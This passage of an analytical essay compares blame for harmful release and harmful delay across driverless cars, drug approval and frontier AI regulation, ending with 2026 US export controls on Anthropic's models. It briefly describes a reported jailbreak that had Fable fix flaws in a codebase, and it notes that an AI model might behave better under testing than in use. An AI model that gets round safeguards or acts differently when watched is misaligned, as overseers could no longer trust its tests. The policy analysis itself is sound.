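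Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. If that were likely, it would be a good reason to demand safer cars before release. In the Cruise case, which is one test of the idea, the industry did not stop. Waymo had driven about 7 million driverless miles by the time of the suspension, and its total grew almost fortyfold in less than three years.

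### Permission and refusal in 2025 and 2026

California's DMV has since both loosened and tightened its rules. CBS News reported that the department enlarged the area where Waymo may operate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter oversight and an end to the state's ban on driverless heavy trucks. In August 2026 the utilities commission approved a Waymo request under its rules for paid rides, six and a half months after the company filed it (CPUC, 2026). Waymo had added to the request in May, so the commission was not necessarily responsible for the whole wait.

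In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after a series of incidents that Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall because its cars had entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times. It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars entered another closed zone near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard".

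By Waymo's account, the incident near Burlingame caused no collision or injury, so the company lost its California freeway service even though there was no identifiable victim. Critics of drug regulators would call this overcautious, but Waymo's safety record can't show whether it was, because its comparison excludes freeways. A car among road workers could also kill several people at once, and the company's earlier fix had failed. The ban was narrow, and rides on ordinary streets continued. Waymo went further than the order and stopped freeway rides in every state (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A crash in Texas or Arizona after California's finding would have been hard to defend.

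Other places have kept the cars out or tried to. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's failure there to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Minneapolis councillors proposed requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi, an idea the mayor criticised (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). San Diego's council unanimously asked California to let cities decide whether and how the cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Much of this opposition concerns jobs or local control, so these delays are only weak evidence that officials fear blame for a crash.

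A city can estimate how many more injury crashes it would have if it refused to allow driverless taxis. Suppose the taxis would drive 50 million miles a year there, with crash rates like those in the table. If every mile replaced a mile driven by a human, the city would avoid about 155 injury crashes a year. If only half the miles did, because taxis also drive empty and carry people who would have taken a train, it would avoid about 61.

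### Whether anyone has paid for delay

No official appears to have lost a job for keeping self-driving cars off the road. The people who object to delay are mostly companies and safety specialists. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, sued in 2025 after the federal government refused to exempt it from a rule about placing warning triangles by hand. Such a suit could overturn an agency's decision, but it doesn't threaten anyone's career. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expected these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause, but it doesn't name any official who was wrong to wait.

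Allowing driverless vehicles on the road has led more directly to legal trouble. The Teamsters (2026), a labour union, sued the DMV to overturn its rules for driverless trucks, arguing that the agency had not properly studied the danger. Politicians have sometimes resisted such pressure. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* notes that California's governor vetoed at least one bill to restrict the trucks.

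The lack of sanctions for delay is harder to explain here than for drugs, because the police know the name of everyone who dies on the road. But nobody can tell which of them a driverless taxi would have saved. Most fatal crashes also have a driver to blame. A family that loses a child to a drunk driver will blame the driver and probably never think of the council that voted against robotaxis.

### Blaming machines and blaming drivers

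Several experiments suggest that people judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. In 2019 Peng Liu and colleagues found that people rated the same crash as more serious when a self-driving car had caused it. In 2021 Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado asked people to judge mistakes made in driving situations of varying difficulty. People blamed both the self-driving car and the human driver less when the situation was hard, but they blamed the car more at every level of difficulty.

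Awad and a larger group of colleagues had found the opposite for crashes in which both a human and a machine made mistakes. In their 2020 study, participants read about cars in which a human and a machine shared control and a pedestrian died. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in such cars.

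This result fits what happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in time, and the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Waymo's taxis have no safety driver, so the company is more exposed to blame.

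People also set high standards in surveys. Liu and colleagues asked about 500 people in China what risk of death they would tolerate, and found that self-driving cars would have to be four or five times as safe as human drivers to be acceptable. In the terms used earlier, that is a *w* of 4 or 5. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found a reason for strict demands that has less to do with morality. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver does not seem safer to them than driving themselves. That belief might lead someone to refuse to ride in a self-driving car, but it is a poor reason to keep the cars from other people.

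Waymo's cars already meet the Chinese respondents' standard on injuries, with a rate between a fifth and a sixth of human drivers' rate. Some cities still resist them, so a demand for extra safety cannot fully explain the resistance. None of these studies asked people to judge an official who had kept safer cars off the road, which would be the most direct test of the critics' claim.

### What the case can show about AI

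Self-driving cars show that good statistics on the harm from delay do not by themselves lead to sanctions for it. If pausing the release of an AI model caused deaths, a reliable estimate of the number would probably not be enough to hold anyone accountable either.

Regulators can also respond more precisely when harms are frequent, small and countable, as they are with self-driving cars. Because crashes had revealed specific faults, California could stop one company while letting its competitor keep running, or close freeways to self-driving cars while leaving streets open. Even so, outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because it voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish theirs. A chatbot's rate of harm would be harder to assess, because its use has no obvious unit equivalent to a mile and there is often no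 human record to compare it with.

Crash rates are a poor guide to rare disasters, which matter more for frontier AI. Suppose that, on average once every billion miles, a software fault made many cars fail at once and killed 50 people. That fault alone would make the cars about four times as deadly as human drivers. Yet the chance of it happening within 271 million miles would be only about one in four, and until it did, the cars' record would look excellent.

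## How frontier AI decisions differ from drug approval

Companies have released most frontier AI models without needing a regulator's approval. Omission bias can therefore push AI decisions towards delay or release, depending on who decides and what happens if they do nothing.

### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose a company has trained an AI model that would help biologists find new drugs but might also help criminals break into hospital computers. If the benefit of releasing a good model equals the harm of releasing a bad one, society should expect to gain from release whenever the chance that the model is good exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that people punish a harmful act twice as severely as an equally harmful omission, much as the reluctant subjects in the vaccine experiment gave double weight to deaths from the vaccine, and that the public is as likely to find out that the company withheld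 a good model as that it released a bad one.

If an AI model needs a regulator's permission for release, allowing the release counts as the act. The regulator receives a sanction of 2 for a harmful release and 1 for a harmful delay, so it will allow release only if the model's chance of being good is at least 2/3, or about 0.67. It will therefore wrongly hold back a model whose chance of being good is 0.6.

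If the government can only halt a release, officials face the heavier sanction for halting a good AI model and the lighter one for allowing a bad one, so the threshold for allowing a release falls to 0.33. They will then wrongly allow a model whose chance of being good is 0.4.

A company that decides alone also considers revenue. Launching and pausing are both public acts, so suppose either error brings a sanction of 1, and release earns revenue worth half a sanction whether or not the AI model turns out good. If *q* is the probability that the model is good, the company releases it when *q* + 0.5 is greater than 1 − *q*, which gives a threshold of 0.25. If customers and investors take the launch for granted and see only the pause as a decision, the sanction for a harmful pause rises to 2 and the threshold falls to 0.17.

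| Who decides | If nobody acts | Release threshold | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that must give permission | The AI model stays unreleased | 0.67 | Harmful delay |
| A government that can only halt a release | The AI model goes on sale | 0.33 | Harmful release |
| A company on its own | The planned launch goes ahead | 0.17 to 0.25 | Harmful release |

The prediction for the company is the least certain of the three because it depends on how large the revenue and sanctions are. If a harmful release cost the company twice as much as a harmful pause, its threshold would be 0.5. The unequal blame that FDA critics complain about would then cancel out the revenue incentive to release. A company that expected to end like Cruise after one bad incident might even be too cautious.

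A default that allows release can also be weaker than it looks. Under the 1938 drug law, thalidomide would have gone on sale if Frances Kelsey had done nothing for 60 days. But each time she found the application incomplete, a new 60-day period began. A government that can easily pause the waiting period for an AI release has something close to the power to decide whether it is allowed.

Halting an AI model becomes harder once people use it. Tetlock and Boettger's subjects tolerated more risk from drugs already on sale than from new ones, especially when they had to justify their answers. The FDA's ability to act also drops significantly once a drug is on the market, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). If a developer has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone may have copied them, and no order can recall every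 copy.

### Which harms people can trace

Omission bias is fairly small in most experiments, so the visibility of the victims may matter more than which option is the default. With AI, mistaken action and mistaken delay can each cause both traceable and untraceable harm.

| | Traceable | Untraceable |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm from release** | Criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer's records show their requests. | Fraudulent emails become more convincing, and a victim cannot tell whether an AI model wrote the one that fooled her. |
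| **Harm from delay** | A developer withdraws an AI model that a hospital used to check prescriptions, and a patient dies of an overdose that it used to catch. | A patient dies of a disease for which an unreleased AI model would have helped researchers find a drug. |

Delaying a new AI model, like delaying a new drug, mostly does harm that no one can trace. Withdrawing a model that people already use does more visible harm, because its users know what they have lost and can complain the same day. Much of the harm from release may also go unnoticed if it consists of many small frauds or mistakes. In Leaver's model, decision-makers avoid whichever error others can expose. They would therefore be too slow to withdraw an AI model whose harms are scattered, and too slow to release a new one if they fear a single spectacular misuse.

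The table lists only harms, so it leaves out the disasters that a pause prevents. Suppose a developer delays an AI model for three months and fixes a flaw that would have let extortionists black out a city. No blackout happens, but the developer cannot prove that one would have, and its customers see only that the product was late.

Kelsey received credit for her caution because doctors in other countries could count the babies that thalidomide had injured. If every AI developer pauses, nobody can see what harm a release would have caused. If only one pauses, a competitor's release may show that the caution was justified, but the harm will still have happened.

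This missing credit lowers the release threshold even if people blame both errors equally. If each error brings a sanction of 1, a successful release brings praise worth 0.5, and a successful pause brings nothing, the decision-maker releases whenever the chance that the AI model is good exceeds 1/2.5, or 0.4, instead of 0.5.

### Voters and disasters that do not happen

Elected officials face a similar problem with floods and hurricanes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in nearly all 3,141 US counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which pays for damage after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year, disaster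 damage and the previous vote.

Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county over the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of that county's vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1 percent increase was associated with about 0.1 percent less damage over the next four years. Healy and Malhotra calculate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over those four years and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

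The $15 figure is uncertain. Allowing for chance alone, the saving in the first four years could range from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The $15 figure is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, so the next project might prevent less damage.

The voting result fits the idea that nobody thanks an official for a disaster that did not happen, but voters may instead have liked receiving money. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They gave no detectable reward for relief that paid for shared services, such as clearing debris, even though people could see the work. Larger preparedness projects earned no more votes than small ones, although they should have been easier to notice. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test visibility more directly.

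Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention before relief and 20 percent would put relief first. They also asked how likely respondents would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on one or the other. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

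The survey told people what the governor had done, which voters in real elections may not know. This could explain why the public favours prevention in a survey but does not reward it at the polls. People may also be more far-sighted when answering survey questions than when voting. However, Gilens and colleagues found that voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, about the usual rate for referendums of that kind.

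Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. An official who responds to expected blame will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had already warned about the state's levees. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of the two top priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there called it their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large fall. An AI disaster might similarly make pauses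 popular for a year or two. But a successful pause would leave nothing to see, unlike a levee, which is visible and gets tested by the next flood.

### Harm beyond any punishment

So far the decision-maker has always risked punishment for a harmful release. The selfish official described earlier expects 0.1 of a sanction for a harmful delay. The table shows how this official's release threshold falls as punishment for a harmful release becomes less likely.

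| Chance of a sanction for harmful release | Release threshold |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

At zero, the official would release anything with the slightest chance of being good, because only delay could lead to punishment.

Two separate problems can make punishment for a disaster weak or impossible. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish "judgment proof" defendants, who cannot pay the damages they owe, from "disappearing" defendants, whom nobody brings to court. After the worst AI disasters, there might also be no victims left to sue or courts left to hear the case.

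The people who release an AI model would suffer in such a disaster along with everyone else, so they have a reason to be cautious even without a law. Even the selfish official would then have a threshold above zero. But someone who considers only the danger to himself and his family will accept far more risk than someone who considers everyone.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses defendants who cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. An electric company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might spend too little on safety.

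Suppose an AI developer could pay at most $100 billion in damages. A good model would be worth $100 billion to society, of which the developer would earn $20 billion, and a bad one would do $1 trillion of harm. Releasing the model benefits society on average only if the chance that it is good exceeds 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. The developer stands to gain $20 billion or lose $100 billion, so its threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. If the chance is 0.87, release earns the developer about $4 billion on average and costs society $43 billion. If a bad model would instead do $10 trillion of harm, society's threshold rises to 0.99, but the developer's stays at 0.83 because its damages are capped.

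A developer with a stock-market value of $1 trillion could not necessarily pay $1 trillion in damages. Much of that value is expected future profit, which would vanish after a disaster.

Because a developer's losses are limited, it also has less reason to take care. A safety test might cost $800 million and cut the chance of the $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The test would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion but the developer's by only $500 million, so the developer would skip it.

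Shavell shows that the developer's decision depends on the liability rule. In the example, the developer was liable for any disaster, however careful it had been. Courts could instead hold it liable only if it had been negligent by skipping the test. Skipping would then have an expected cost of $1 billion, while running the test would cost $800 million and remove the liability, so the developer would run it. This works only if judges know which precautions a careful developer would take, and frontier AI has few settled standards for them to apply.

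### Insurance and near misses

Governments could require developers to insure against the full harm, much as most American states require drivers to carry smaller amounts of insurance. Few developers would buy that much coverage voluntarily. For example, if a man with $30,000 in assets insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

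With compulsory insurance, a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster would add about $10 billion to the developer's premium. Running the $800 million test would halve that addition, so the developer would run it. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the developer ran the test. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance requirements tend to make people more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when they cannot. An insured developer whose premium never changes has less reason to run the test than an uninsured one that could lose everything it owns.

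Insurers would need $1 trillion to pay the claim, and they would have to price a risk that nobody has measured. Compulsory insurance is therefore much more promising for an attack on a hospital than for a disaster that could bankrupt the insurer too.

Another reply is to make developers pay heavily for near misses. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. In the example, the developer can pay only $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss. At a 1 percent chance of disaster, the unpaid $900 billion has an expected value of $9 billion. If there is also a 20 percent chance of a near miss, charging $45 billion for each one would make up the difference, and the developer could afford it.

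Penalizing near misses helps only with disasters that give some warning. A court would also have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe. A developer facing a $45 billion bill would have a strong reason to hide the incident, so concealment would need to carry equally severe penalties. California suspended Cruise partly for failing to disclose what its car had done.

Shavell discusses several other remedies. A government could admit only companies with large assets, but this would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm though not for the worst case. It could make owners or parent companies liable, or threaten managers with prison. It could also require precautions before the risky activity begins. Requiring precautions is the natural choice for harms that cannot be punished afterward, because it does not depend on anyone being left to sue or be sued. But the regulator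 has to know which precautions to require.

### Why approval works less easily for AI

Daniel Carpenter, whose models and history of the FDA treat reputation as central to its decisions, has examined whether the agency's methods would suit frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that approval regulation relies on conditions that drug regulators can take for granted. A drug regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and which tests the maker has run, and has a good idea of what might go wrong.

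A drug is a particular molecule, but an AI model can change after its developer has tested it, because other people may train it further or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. The regulator then has to decide which changes create a new product. Carpenter (2024) points out in an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a broad definition of a new product would spread inspectors so thinly that they missed dangers, while a narrow one would let dangerous products escape review. Changing versions also make evidence harder to combine. Thousands of patients who take the same pill provide data about one product, but thousands of people using modified AI models may be using different products.

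Drug regulators also know where to look for most side effects. For example, they can measure liver damage in each patient and estimate how often a drug causes it. For frontier AI, nobody has a complete list of possible disasters or reliable odds for each. Developers use red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave, but these testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than in use.

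Viscusi and Zeckhauser's account of uncertain risks suggests that a regulator that feared blame would probably respond to these gaps by assuming the worst about dangers it could not measure, and so hold back AI models worth releasing. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against this, since being able to imagine the end of the world, as anyone can, does not by itself justify the strictest rule. But a regulator could make the opposite mistake by treating clean test results as proof of safety.

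Harm from an AI model can spread beyond the country that approved the model, and the model can be dangerous before anyone approves it. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves could copy and use an unreleased AI model. If one country regulates strictly, developers may move to a country that does not. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. They add that countries do not inevitably weaken their rules to attract companies, since Europe's drug rules moved towards the stricter American ones.

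Responsibility for an AI model is also divided. One company may build it, another may modify it, and a third may sell it to the public. The seller may control the safeguards but lack the expertise, or the access to the developer's secrets, to test them properly. AI has few equivalents of the doctors and insurers who help enforce drug rules by refusing to prescribe or pay for unapproved medicines.

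Even the FDA struggles to make companies do what they have promised. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they owed. Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI, but they consider neither permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could use data centres to identify who is doing it, and drug regulators needed most of a century to develop their methods.

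They suggest that governments could start with lighter rules, such as requiring developers to register AI models and report incidents, and learn from the results. But they concede that this approach has a serious flaw, because the first lesson could be a disaster that is hard to recover from. The most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

### The case for requiring approval

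*Certified Safe* partly answers the objections about theft and changing products. Under its scheme, a developer would need permission before training any AI model using more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator would monitor the training, agree with the developer on safety requirements and the experiments to test each one, and then specify how the developer could use the finished product. Few companies can afford to train such models, which would keep the number of reviews manageable.

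If oversight began before training, the regulator could require protection against theft and look for secret use inside the company. But according to the proposal, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for testing them. The regulator would therefore have the legal power to refuse approval before it had good evidence for deciding when to refuse.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it thinks regulators may have the most power when a product needs their approval before sale. A company that cannot sell its product until it satisfies the regulator has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as an ordinary expense. AI Now thinks the FDA's methods suit particular uses of AI, such as reading medical scans, better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can test whether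 a scan reader finds tumours, but it cannot list everything people might do with a chatbot.

AI Now also wants developers to show that their products work, as drug companies have had to do since 1962. That requirement slowed drug approval. For AI, however, it could make the harm from delay easier to see, because the regulator would have a written estimate of the benefits it was withholding and would have to explain why the risks outweighed them.

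Critics reply that any approval system would be too slow. In R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson point out that developers update AI systems every week or even every day. Many formal reviews would be out of date before the regulator finished them, and each review would give opponents of AI another chance to block the technology. Thierer and Chilson would rather have existing agencies regulate particular uses, as the FDA already does for medical devices.

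Frequent updates make the default especially important. If every update needed permission, a regulator's inaction would delay hundreds of updates a year, including those that repair safety flaws. If only large training runs needed permission, most updates would reach users immediately, including any small change that made an approved AI model dangerous. A regulator could reduce both problems by letting developers release repairs immediately, with review afterwards, provided it could tell a repair from a new ability.

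## Blame for releasing and for withholding AI models in 2026

The United States had no formal approval system for AI models in 2026, but government action twice kept a leading model from most of the people who wanted it. Security specialists, legislators and customers complained about delay, while regulators and safety campaigners accused developers of recklessness. The table sorts the main cases by the error critics alleged.

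| Case | Error alleged | Who blamed whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Harmful release | The Commerce Department blamed Anthropic | Export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off both models for 19 days |
| The export controls on those models | Harmful delay | Security specialists and members of Congress blamed the administration | An open letter, written questions and a hearing |
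| The limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Harmful delay | OpenAI objected to the government's process | None known |
| AI leaders' support for a slowdown | Harmful delay | Four subscribers blamed four AI companies | An antitrust lawsuit |
| The breach of an Australian Medicare portal | Harmful release | Australia's prime minister blamed OpenAI | A public rebuke |
| Safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI | Harmful release | The Federal Trade Commission investigated both | Subpoenas |
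| Anthropic's work on self-improving AI | Reckless development | More than 1,000 signers of a statement blamed Anthropic | Possible damage to its reputation |

The press chose these cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often either error leads to blame. The table would omit a developer that quietly dropped a useful model, or one whose model helped with thousands of small frauds. Still, one case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that Congress had never investigated a failure to approve a drug, but members of Congress demanded an explanation for the AI export controls within a week.

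### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* describes it as capable of advanced cybersecurity work, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for attacks. Mythos 5 was a closely related version with some of the safeguards lifted.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that this shutdown was the government's real goal.

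The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

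Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but it had some support from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Amazon had reportedly raised the concern with the White House, and Moussouris said she had seen its findings and that the prompts were of a kind that helps defenders. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the government's export-control agency, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risk. Without seeing that assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a harmful delay or a sensible precaution.

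They also cannot be sure that officials acted out of fear of an AI disaster. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, the case is weak evidence of how officials weigh the two errors.

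Others thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. It had described the first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly, and Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps calling its product a munition. Such warnings increase the blame an official can expect for a harmful release, because ignoring the developer's own warning would be hard to excuse. They may therefore make the official less willing to allow a release, even when the danger stays the same. Developers who notice this will have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

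### Who was harmed by the withdrawal

By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Fortune (2026) quotes the signers' complaint that the order took the best models away from defenders, who use them to find flaws in their own software before criminals do.

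Scientific American gives two examples of this kind of work. Mozilla said its Firefox team had used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which the team then fixed. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, said it had tested Mythos on its live code and found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a more serious attack. The examples show how much the models could help defenders, but neither company was describing harm from the shutdown.

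The critics named groups that might suffer, such as banks, foreign partners and operators of critical infrastructure, but no particular victim, and one would be hard to find. Suppose criminals had broken into a hospital's computers on 20 June through a flaw that Fable might have found. To blame the order, the hospital would have to show that it would have scanned the software in time, that Fable would have found the flaw, and that staff would have fixed it before the attack. If each step had an even chance given the earlier ones, the chance that the model would have prevented the break-in would be only one in eight.

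According to SC Media, the letter also calls the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that is right, withdrawing them did little to stop criminals, who could get similar help elsewhere. But defenders could have used the same alternatives, so they lost less from the withdrawal, just as heart patients lost less from the delay of timolol if they could take propranolol.

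The critics could reply that the jailbreak exposed only ordinary capabilities, while approved defenders were using much more of what the models could do. This reply is stronger for Mythos than for Fable, whose safeguards were so broad that many users had complained about them.

### Losing a model and waiting for one

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance to use it. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks. It also objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders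 and foreign partners, which is another list of groups that identifies no individual victim.

OpenAI scheduled the full release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, until the government withdrew the controls on 1 July. The two delays were similar in length, but nearly 150 specialists protested against the loss of access to Anthropic's models, while the clearest complaint about OpenAI's postponed launch came from OpenAI itself.

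This fits the suggestion that people notice the loss of something they already use more than the late arrival of something new. Other differences could also explain it. OpenAI had agreed to the limits and told customers to expect a broad release soon, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access overnight, with no date for its return.

### Whether any official paid a price

Legislators' first reactions were cautious. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reports that Senator Angus King called the order "pretty extreme" and wanted to see its basis. Representative Andrew Garbarino defended treating AI hacking as a security issue but worried about cutting off American defenders. Senator Mike Rounds wanted a briefing before judging it.

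On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they ask for the technical evidence, and ask whether other public models had the same abilities and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also ask what criteria and timetable would govern the models' return, and who would decide. To answer, an official would have to justify the delay much as Richard Crout, the FDA's head of drug review, had to justify approving propranolol for angina.

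Kessler faced more questions at a budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Representative Pramila Jayapal that letters like the one to Anthropic, unlike licence applications, did not need review by several departments. Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. The agency wanted its enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million, so refusing the money would have been a substantial penalty.

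At the same hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that the agency had been too passive. Four committee chairmen had asked it the previous October to act on risky technologies such as chip-making equipment and undersea cables, and it had not. Kessler was therefore criticised at the hearing both for restricting one technology and for failing to restrict others. Neither he nor Lutnick appears to have lost any authority as a result.

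The officials who did leave worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in a letter to the department, Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had abruptly removed both Fall and Collin Burns from the centre's leadership, and asked why.

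If the White House did force them out, its reasons are unknown. It might have thought the centre too strict, too lenient or disloyal, so their departures can't count as punishment for either error.

The administration publicly attacked a security researcher whom Anthropic had brought in to help assess Amazon's concerns, portraying the researcher as a "radical Democrat", as Axios reported. This partly fits the pattern the FDA's critics would expect, in which people are attacked for letting a product through, because the researcher was helping a company that wanted its models back on sale. But the attack came from the officials who had withheld the models, not from an angry public.

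### An approval system that officials deny

Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and it barred any compulsory licence. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

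Kessler, however, told the House committee that the companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and Roytburg and Nolan note that it has no published criteria and no appeal.

This arrangement makes it hard to blame anyone for delay. OpenAI said it had acted at the government's request, while the White House said the choice was the company's. Kessler said CAISI assessed models, not his agency. But Senator Budd's office (2026) had already asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

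If confusion over who is responsible halves the selfish official's chance of a sanction for harmful delay, from 10 to 5 percent, the release threshold rises from 0.89 to about 0.94. If the confusion also halved the chance of a sanction for harmful release, the threshold would stay at 0.89. But a formal record of who decided what is probably more important for exposing harmful delay than harmful release, because a visible disaster will lead to an investigation anyway.

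The Cato Institute argues that the current system is in some ways worse than an "FDA for AI". Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but it points out that such an agency would have to base its decisions on specific risks, explain them publicly and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the White House. Fable came back with tighter safeguards, and more of its requests now go to weaker models, so some of the harm to users continued after 1 July. Neither users nor Anthropic's competitors know what standard the model had failed to meet.

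Cato is right that a system with published reasons would be easier to challenge, but a formal AI regulator, though perhaps fairer, might also be slower. The government held back each of these two models for less than three weeks, while the FDA's target for a standard drug review is 10 months.

The count of days also leaves out delays that developers impose on themselves. Security specialists told Axios that companies afraid of a similar order might remove abilities that defenders rely on. Nobody outside a company would know it had weakened a model for this reason, so this may be the informal system's greatest harm and the one least likely to lead to complaints.

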